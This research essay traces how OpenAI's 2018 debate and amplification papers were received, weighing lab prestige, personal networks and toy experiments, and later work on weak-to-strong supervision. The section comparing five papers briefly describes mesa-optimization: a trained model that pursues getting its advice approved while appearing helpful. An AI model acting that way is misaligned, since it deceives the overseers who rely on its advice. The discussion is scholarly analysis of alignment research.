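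Other experiments are harder to interpret. Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers, replaced their authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them. Nine went unrecognised, and the journals rejected eight of those. The rejections could reflect bias, but some of the eight papers would probably have failed a second review even under their real authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues describe a test at NeurIPS which suggested that a second committee would accept only 38% to 64% of the papers the first one had chosen.

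The effect also varies between studies. In Rebecca Blank's experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, hiding authors' names made no significant difference for those at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little effect on how researchers rated abstracts. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are rare, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions.

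Newer research hasn't settled whether hiding names makes reviewing fairer. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes a large field study, led by Tim Pleskac of Indiana University, which found that the answer is more complicated than many people expect. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 survey of the evidence, adds that small biases can add up to large disparities across many people and decisions.

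### Why preprints are different

All these reviewers had agreed to read a paper and judge it. The debate and amplification papers were posted on arXiv, where nobody had to read or judge them, and most researchers probably never noticed them.

The most relevant results are about what people choose to read. In the WSDM experiment, reviewers who could see the names asked for 22% fewer papers than those who couldn't. Tomkins and Heavlin (2017), in *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, report that these reviewers' odds of asking for a paper from a top institution were about 15% above parity. In the finance experiment, about a third more people agreed to review the paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name than when it carried an unknown author's. If preprints work similarly, OpenAI's name would have brought the two papers a modest number of extra readers.

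The effect could be larger on arXiv, where readers have far more papers to choose from and can narrow them down quickly by looking for a familiar lab. It could also be larger for a conceptual proposal. Readers can't check whether debate would work for a transit system the way they can check a new image classifier, by running it, so they may rely more on who is proposing it.

Someone deciding whether to read the debate paper in May 2018 could judge it by its title, abstract, authors and lab. Peer review could have given readers more information. *An alignment journal coming soon*, a plan for a new journal, argues that reviewers help a research community decide which ideas deserve its attention, and that some kinds of alignment research have no suitable pool of reviewers.

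The experiments also compare a prestigious name with an unknown one or none at all. The change from Christiano's blog to OpenAI's papers was different, because people who read about AI safety already knew him well. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum, Christiano listed ways his research might have done harm. One was that people might feel they had to engage with his writing "to be taken seriously". OpenAI's name could add little to his standing with those readers, but it could add more with machine-learning researchers who had never heard of him.

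### The same idea on a blog and on arXiv

Amplification allows a rough comparison of how the idea was treated before and after it carried OpenAI's name, since Christiano had published it under his own name for years. Hardly anything about debate was public before OpenAI's paper, so the same comparison isn't possible, but the paper's reception does show how a different idea was treated under the same lab's name.

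| | Amplification under Christiano's name | OpenAI's amplification paper, to 2019 | OpenAI's debate paper, to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Long critiques from Yudkowsky, Armstrong and other forum readers | Praise from Shah and Leike, few forum comments | Forum posts and a Cambridge seminar |
| Press | None known | None known | *MIT Technology Review* |
| Other researchers' papers | DeepMind cited a 2017 work by Christiano alone | DeepMind compared its own method with amplification | A paper on question answering cited it |
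| Outside tests | Ought began experiments with people | None known of the full training loop | Vaniver's games, and a mathematical model from Oxford |

Amplification doesn't seem to have gained much of a new audience when it became an OpenAI paper. Its most careful critics responded to the posts rather than the paper, and Ought had started its tests months before the paper came out. Even Leike, who found the paper clear, rated Cotra's guest post just as highly.

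This comparison puts the paper at a slight disadvantage, since forum readers had already debated the idea thoroughly. The paper needed to reach people who didn't read the forums, and if it did, there is little evidence of it. Compiling citation counts wouldn't settle this either. Researchers often don't cite blog posts that influenced them, as OpenAI's own reference lists show, so the counts would understate the blog's influence.

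Interest in AI safety was also growing for other reasons. In a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said discussion of safety had grown faster than AI itself. Major machine-learning conferences used to have at most one paper explicitly about getting AI systems to do what people want, and now had a few. He thought the extra discussion had mostly made machine-learning researchers "a little bit annoyed". A paper on amplification would probably have found more readers in 2018 than in 2014, whoever published it.

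The podcast's producers put OpenAI's name in the episode's title, evidently because they thought it would attract listeners. But they referred listeners to Christiano's blog for an explanation of iterated amplification.

The debate paper is the best evidence that OpenAI's name alone wasn't enough to attract attention. The amplification paper came from the same lab, shared two authors with the debate paper and had its own blog announcement, but only the debate paper drew a magazine article and a seminar. Debate was a new idea that anyone who has watched a courtroom drama can picture, and it came with a game people could play. Amplification takes longer to explain, and its experiments were about permutations and shortest paths.

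The debate proposal may still have needed OpenAI's name to get press coverage. *MIT Technology Review* probably wouldn't have asked three academics about it if two graduate students had posted it. But a news article is a small benefit, and the academics in this one raised serious doubts. None of them seems to have accepted the idea on OpenAI's authority.

A paper on amplification without a lab's name on it would have allowed a cleaner test of the name's effect. Christiano could have put one on arXiv at any time, but he wrote blog posts until he had OpenAI colleagues to write papers with. The name's effect is hard to isolate because the paper format, the co-authors and the experiments came at the same time.

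### What machine-learning researchers find credible

The papers' format may have mattered more than OpenAI's name. Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study in which 28 machine-learning researchers, drawn from a random selection of authors at three leading conferences in 2021, rated introductory readings on AI safety. They preferred readings aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by machine-learning researchers.

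These features appeared together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Its participants may have trusted people in their own field or liked the way such people write. A talk by Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, also did surprisingly well with them, so a credential isn't always necessary, at least when the content suits the audience.

In 2018 an outsider writing about alignment would have faced readers who were suspicious of the subject as well as unfamiliar with it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. OpenAI's name could have helped by showing that people who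 built AI systems took the subject seriously.

OpenAI was prestigious. Wiblin, introducing his 2017 interview with Amodei, called it one of the most elite groups of machine-learning researchers and said it had $1 billion at its disposal. Its finances fell well short of this reputation, since its 2018 revenue was only a small fraction of that amount.

Even a machine-learning researcher who had never heard of OpenAI would have had reasons to read the papers, because the authors had credentials of their own. Amodei had a physics PhD from Princeton, had worked at Google and Baidu, and had helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a well-known speech-recognition system. Irving had a computer science PhD from Stanford and, according to the Future of Life Institute, had worked at Google Brain on using neural networks to prove theorems. Christiano had a recent PhD in learning theory and a paper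 at NeurIPS.

### Safety as ordinary research

Amodei's strategy for winning over his field didn't depend much on prestige. He told Wiblin that he had followed the AI safety community for a while and disliked how it described the problem. Its members talked about utility functions and incentives in very abstract terms, which hid their assumptions and suggested no next steps. Many machine-learning researchers thought safety meant worrying about malevolent machines, or feared that talking about it would encourage such worries.

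He wanted to give them research they would recognise. If a problem is too abstract or too far in the future to study directly, researchers can look for a similar one to test now. His model was reinforcement learning, which uses the same general framework for an agent crossing a small grid and a program that plays Go. Safety researchers could likewise try principles on weak systems first and keep improving them as the systems became more powerful. He thought such research could be aimed at human-level AI without constantly mentioning it.

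*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of another discussion that July, describes a stricter standard. Amodei said that safety research should be worth doing as machine learning even for someone who didn't care about long-term safety. This would keep it tied to experiments and make it more likely to be useful later. He also said that the field had many more promising directions than people to pursue them, so progress depended heavily on what individual researchers found interesting. That gives an author at any organization a good reason to write for those researchers in their own terms.

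The 2017 preferences paper met this standard easily, because it let people train systems for tasks that had no programmed reward. The amplification paper adopted the vocabulary but gave ordinary researchers much less to use, because the tasks that might need its method were out of reach. The debate paper did a little better, because question-answering researchers connected it to their own problem within sixteen months.

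A famous lab's name can persuade someone to open a paper, but the reader still has to find something in it to work on. Several of Amodei's colleagues had wondered what the preferences paper had to do with powerful AI. A sceptical colleague could ask, by contrast, what amplification had to do with the machine learning of 2018.

### What a job at OpenAI provided

OpenAI's most important contribution was probably paid research time. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that his job combined writing code, running experiments, and working out which problems mattered and what to do about them. Before that he was a graduate student who wrote a blog. The experiments probably didn't require a rich lab. The publication Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics processors, which a university could afford, was enough to train a language model. The digit game and the five puzzles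 were smaller projects than that.

The lab also gave the authors colleagues to persuade. Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI believed a safety team had to be at the forefront of AI, partly because it would then be better placed to build safety into the final system. In his 2021 session, Christiano named two candidates for the work he was proudest of. One was the line of theory from approval-directed agents to iterated amplification and its limits, which he could do on a blog. The other was making it more practical to train systems on human feedback "and getting people excited about it at OpenAI", which he had to work there to do.

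OpenAI hired people who kept working on the proposals after publication, which its reputation alone would not have achieved. Beth Barnes, who led the Cambridge seminar, later joined OpenAI, though nobody knows whether she would have gone there without the debate paper. OpenAI could pay her and her colleagues to spend months looking for flaws in the debate proposal, and they found the worst one, obfuscated arguments.

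Working for a lab also has drawbacks, which have grown. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they started selling products. One former employee remembers policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher says that claims about how good AI will be are held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A reader today might therefore trust a safety paper less because it has OpenAI's name on it. There is little reason to distrust the 2018 papers on these grounds, since they came from a non-profit with nothing to sell and discussed at length what might go wrong.

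### Where the authors went

The authors took their ideas to other organizations when they left OpenAI. Irving kept working on debate at Google DeepMind and then at the UK AI Security Institute. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which ran its own debate experiment in 2023. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

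Two early readers of the debate paper also moved. Shah joined the DeepMind team that later trained a model by debate. Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI and was running its alignment team by 2021.

Much of the important work on debate appeared where the authors and their friends went to work, as you would expect if personal connections mattered more than OpenAI's name. There are exceptions, such as the New York University experiments with hidden passages and the later work by Carro and colleagues, which have no obvious connection to the original team, but most came years later. If the name had been the main attraction, you would instead expect a burst of interest in 2018 from machine-learning researchers who didn't know the authors.

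Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described this kind of network in their 2024 paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that AI safety has its own "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members meet through web forums and career advice, forecast AI progress, write research papers and run prize competitions, and these activities reinforce one another. The community keeps its influence on how others think about AI as its members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

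Both proposals fit this description well. Almost everyone who responded in detail belonged to the community or was loosely connected to it, and could judge the ideas without relying on a lab's reputation. Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues. One common answer, which Transformer quotes, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This was nearly true for amplification in particular.

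A network like this keeps people working on an idea, but it also makes their interest in the idea harder to interpret. When a DeepMind team led by one of debate's inventors works on debate, its work isn't independent evidence that the idea is good. The same researchers would probably have continued with debate even if the original preprint had listed no affiliation.

### Why Christiano left

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. That spring, he told forum readers that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it for several reasons. He would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team.

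So amplification's inventor wanted to continue the theory behind it outside OpenAI, even though the proposal had appeared under the lab's name. He had spent years there largely to help establish a team that would apply the best available methods to the most advanced models, and he still recommended the lab to people who wanted to do that. He thought such teams learned what alignment takes in practice and built up "social capital", which could help if a better idea came along later.

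Working at OpenAI had also made Christiano better at theory. He said it had given him a better sense of which assumptions about machine learning were reasonable. His favourite of his own blog posts was still the one on approval-directed agents, which he had written in 2014, years before he joined OpenAI.

At the Alignment Research Center he planned to look for methods that labs could adopt immediately, describe them publicly, talk to people at the labs and help them put the methods into practice. He needed access to the labs for this, but not a job at one. By 2021 he probably already had that access, since he had worked with many of the people he would need to convince.

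## Did the small experiments change how the proposals were treated?

The digit game and the five puzzles had little visible effect on how other researchers used the proposals. Later work on debate mostly builds on the idea, and some of it on the theorem, but hardly anyone has used the measured results. In 2023 a team at OpenAI put both papers in the same category as papers with no experiments.

### What later researchers took from the debate paper

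People could draw on the debate paper for its idea, its theorem about PSPACE, or its finding that the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Eight works from 2018 onwards give some sense of which of these three things people used. The works matter in the history of AI debate but aren't a random sample of everything that cites the paper, so they can't give reliable percentages. Seven come from people who work on AI alignment, and three of those share an author with the debate paper. The eighth, the 2019 question-answering paper about picking out evidence from a text, comes from outside that field.

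Seven of the eight papers take up the idea. Only DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* discusses the digit result, and it immediately asks whether the truth would keep its advantage in other settings. Kovařík and Carey used the rules of the digit game in their mathematical model, but not its win rates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected to the theorem, arguing that the original framework assumes an honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed their own game to avoid this assumption. In the slides for their conference talk, they motivated the whole subject with complexity theory, where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

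OpenAI's own follow-up worked with people rather than images. *Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. The team asked how someone who isn't an expert can get correct and helpful answers from people who are. It didn't move on to harder images or train the debaters, as it might have if it had seen the digit game as the first in a series.

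In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman credits the debate paper as a main source for a research agenda on AI debates moderated by people. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, set out how a developer might one day use debate to argue that a system is safe. Seven years after the original paper, they were still listing the assumptions and further research that debate needs.

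There is less evidence about the amplification paper. DeepMind's researchers compared their method with amplification, and Barnes and colleagues called their work closely related to it, but no later experiment is known to build on the paper's five puzzles.

### "Theoretical frameworks and toy problems"

The eighth work, OpenAI's preprint *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is about supervising AI systems much more capable than people. It describes most earlier research as having one of two shortcomings. Some of that research addressed the central problem but was "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". The rest studied people supervising today's models, which may not pose the difficulties that superhuman models would.

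Their examples of theory and toy problems are the debate paper, the amplification paper, DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda, and two works from 2019 on the foundations of alignment. Of these, only the two OpenAI papers reported experiments, so the comparison put papers with small experiments in the same category as papers with none.

Jan Leike is a co-author, so the list includes his own 2018 agenda. The 2017 preferences paper, which he also co-wrote, appears among the studies of today's models, as do OpenAI's book summaries. The book summaries applied something like amplification to a real task, but they were placed in that category because people can already judge a summary if they have time to read the book.

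The label fits the experiments, which OpenAI had called "toy" in 2018. It fits debate as a whole less well, since the theorem was a real result and other researchers had found a serious flaw in the game by 2020. But the team's main complaint was that nobody could make steady experimental progress on the problem the team cared about. The peer-reviewed version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) kept the sentence almost unchanged.

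Their alternative was to let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved despite its poor teacher:

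performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. The amplification experiments had included a similar comparison, but Christiano and colleagues didn't turn it into a score that others could try to improve on.

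On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by the weakest supervisor typically recovered about 25% of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. When the models had to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10%.

Of the three kinds of task they tested, that last one is the closest to the problem OpenAI had described in 2018, because a chatbot's training signal comes from a model that predicts people's preferences. The result was discouraging, and Burns and colleagues concluded that simply training on human-level supervision probably won't be enough for superhuman models. The experiment only approximates the real problem, because GPT-4 had learned from a huge amount of text by people who knew the answers to questions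 like these, and a model working on something beyond human ability wouldn't have that help. But it used capable models on ordinary tasks, and it could produce results the researchers didn't want.

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, in which a model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one. This improved the results on chess puzzles. Bootstrapping resembles Christiano's early proposal for a chain of overseers, although his overseer was supposed to think for a long time before judging, and these models got no extra time or assistants. The OpenAI team credited the idea to two works that Christiano had written alone, not to the amplification paper from their own lab.

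Other researchers soon used the set-up. In 2026 Anthropic built teams of AI agents to do alignment research and tested them on weak-to-strong supervision. Its researchers wanted to give well-specified problems to the agents so that people would have more time for vaguer ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weak supervisor but has it only suggest revisions to the strong model's work, rather than label answers or pick a winner. A weak model may be able to do this even when it can't solve the task.

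### Five papers side by side

Any effect of the toy experiments might show up in a comparison between the two OpenAI papers and similar papers that had no experiments, or much bigger ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had no experiments and no major lab's name. It analysed "mesa-optimization", in which a trained model itself pursues a goal. For instance, a model trained to recommend transit designs might end up trying to get its recommendations approved, which would look the same as giving good advice until the two called for different recommendations.

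| Paper | Date | Major lab | Experiments | Publication | OpenAI's description in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback | NeurIPS, peer reviewed | Supervision of today's models |
| Debate | May 2018 | OpenAI | Digit game | Preprint | Theory and toy problems |
| Amplification | October 2018 | OpenAI | Five puzzles | Preprint | Theory and toy problems |
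| Reward modeling | November 2018 | DeepMind | None | Preprint | Theory and toy problems |
| Learned optimization | June 2019 | None | None | Preprint | Theory and toy problems |

Burns and colleagues cite the 2017 paper among the sources of the main method developers use to align today's models, which is to reward whatever human evaluators rate highly. None of the other four papers led to anything so widely used. One might conclude that substantial experiments win people over and toy experiments don't.

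But the 2017 method was also useful straight away. A person can tell which of two Pong clips is better, so it was possible to run substantial experiments and for other people to use the method. The easier problem may explain both why the experiments were better and why the method was more widely used.

The two 2018 OpenAI papers are a closer comparison, and they suggest that the experiments did not matter much. Both papers had OpenAI's name and a toy experiment, but researchers later tested debate far more than amplification. If anything, the amplification experiments were more thorough, because they trained the model that was supposed to improve, while the debaters in the digit game were untrained search programs.

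The five papers in the table are also not independent cases. Each has Christiano or Leike among its authors or the people it thanks. Hubinger and his co-authors, for example, thanked both of them, along with Shah, Shlegeris and Armstrong, for their help. When Filan interviewed Hubinger in 2021, he introduced him as a former OpenAI intern who had worked on theoretical safety research with Christiano. The table therefore doesn't show how an idea from complete outsiders would be treated. The papers differ in subject, difficulty, date and peer review as well as in their experiments, so five are too few to tell which difference was responsible for how they were treated.

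More papers would help, but citation counts would be a doubtful way to compare them. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled citations for hundreds of safety papers and warned that a count measures, at best, how much people discuss a paper. They also found that papers on the edge of the subject can dominate the rankings because they have a wider audience. The 2017 paper would have this problem because anyone training a chatbot has a reason to cite it, even if they don't care about the long-term risks that concerned its authors.

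A commenter on the database pointed out two papers on making image classifiers more robust, published in the same year with the same first author. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors but left out the other, which had four times as many citations and introduced a benchmark that other researchers could run their own classifiers on. One pair proves very little, but it fits with the reuse of OpenAI's weak-to-strong set-up in that researchers seem to value experiments they can use for their own purposes.

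### What the small experiments were good for

Each of the 2018 experiments could have failed, and failure on such easy problems would have been informative, even though success on them is only weak evidence that the methods would work on hard ones.

Building a working system also shows that a proposal is complete enough to run. It forces researchers to settle details that other teams can then copy or object to.

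Kovařík and Carey made the best use of the digit game. Because its rules were exact, they could change one condition at a time and work out when the liar would win. They might well have written their paper without the 88.9% figure, but the game itself made the paper easier to write.

OpenAI published no win rates for the cat-and-dog website, yet Vaniver found weaknesses in the debate proposal after only a few games, which suggests that finding them didn't require a measured result. The proposal concerns human judges, so people need to try it, and an informal game between people tested more of it than hundreds of digit games between search programs.

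### How a small result can mislead

The danger of a toy experiment is that readers will credit it to the whole theory when it tested only one part. Suppose amplification works for the transit question only if training stays stable and planners can split up their questions well. Someone might start out 60% confident in the first condition and 30% confident in the second. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is

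0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

The puzzles go well, and this person becomes 90% confident that training will be stable, which raises the overall chance to 27%. It can't rise above 30% however well the puzzles go, because no planner took part in them. The good result is evidence, but mostly about the condition that was already more likely to hold.

Readers of the abstract of "AI safety via debate" can easily miss the doubt about whether people can judge debates, because the improvement from 59.4% to 88.9% is a precise result and easier to remember. If the paper had contained only the argument, they would have had to decide whether the argument was any good.

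Researchers also choose their toy problems knowing what the method needs. There are always rules for splitting up a permutation, so it is a natural choice for testing amplification, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether tasks in general have such rules. Starting there was reasonable, since a task that obviously can't be split would have been a strange first test. Still, success on five puzzles chosen this way is weaker evidence than success on five puzzles picked by a sceptic.

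There is little sign that the 2018 results misled anyone. DeepMind's researchers raised the right doubt within months, Worley skipped the digit experiment, and OpenAI's team went on to study people. But most of the readers who left a record were specialists, and people who read only the abstract would be more likely to have been misled.

On balance, the experiments were worth running because they took few resources and ruled out some basic ways the proposals could have failed. They also gave the papers empirical results to report, but later researchers found the debate game and its complexity theorem more useful.

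### Where a conceptual paper can go now

In 2018, machine-learning conferences had no obvious place for a paper that was mainly an argument. ICML created one for its 2024 meeting. Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, invited papers that take a stand on a question in machine learning, and listed the AI safety community's concerns among the topics. Reviewers would look for a compelling case that deserved more attention, even if they disagreed with it. These papers appear in the conference proceedings, and ICML expected to accept them at about the same rate as ordinary papers.

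NeurIPS followed in 2025. It received 657 position papers that year and rejected 140 (21%) before review. Some authors thought the track was biased against technical subjects. NeurIPS (2026) responded by recruiting reviewers from the same pool as its other tracks, but explained that many of the rejected papers amounted to claims that the authors' method was superior and that others should adopt or investigate it.

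That comes close to describing the debate paper. Irving and his co-authors proposed a method and asked others to investigate it, but didn't claim to have shown that debate was superior. ICML's 2026 rules likewise send technical papers without a real position to the main track, where reviewers emphasise original research and novel results. The digit game would have had to compete there with experiments on real tasks, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked why it wasn't compared with a single adviser.

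"AI safety via debate" could have been rewritten as a position paper. ICML wants a position to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie meets that standard quite well. The paper's long section of worries would have supplied most of the required discussion of opposing views. It would have needed a new title, since the current one doesn't state a position. It would also have needed a recommendation, perhaps that researchers should test whether people can judge such debates before building systems that depend on that ability.

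NeurIPS now accepts reasoning as well as experiments as support for a position. Submissions are limited to nine pages and must be ready for double-blind review, so reviewers wouldn't officially know that a paper came from OpenAI. Authors can't move a paper to another track if they choose the wrong one, which is a risk for a paper that combines argument, theorem and experiment.

The successors to the 2018 papers avoided this by being more specialised. In 2024, ICML published "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which reports measurements on large models, and a paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which proves results about debate. Machine-learning reviewers already know how to assess both kinds of paper.

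Posting a conceptual paper without peer review has since become harder. 404 Media reported in 2025 that arXiv had stopped accepting computer science position papers and review articles unless the authors could show that the work had passed peer review. ArXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Language models had made it quick to write papers without new results, and arXiv's moderators were getting hundreds of review articles a month. NeurIPS (2026) had a similar worry and required people to write the text of their position papers themselves, using AI only for minor tasks such as copy-editing.

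The two OpenAI papers would probably still get onto arXiv, because each presents a method and reports new results. DeepMind's agenda and the paper on learned optimization are original research, but a moderator handling many submissions could mistake either for a position paper, particularly if the authors were unknown. The rule therefore gives anyone with a conceptual proposal a new reason to attach a small experiment, whether or not it tests anything important. AI agents can now run many such experiments with little effort, so an experiment will be weaker evidence than it was in 2018 that the authors have thought the proposal through.
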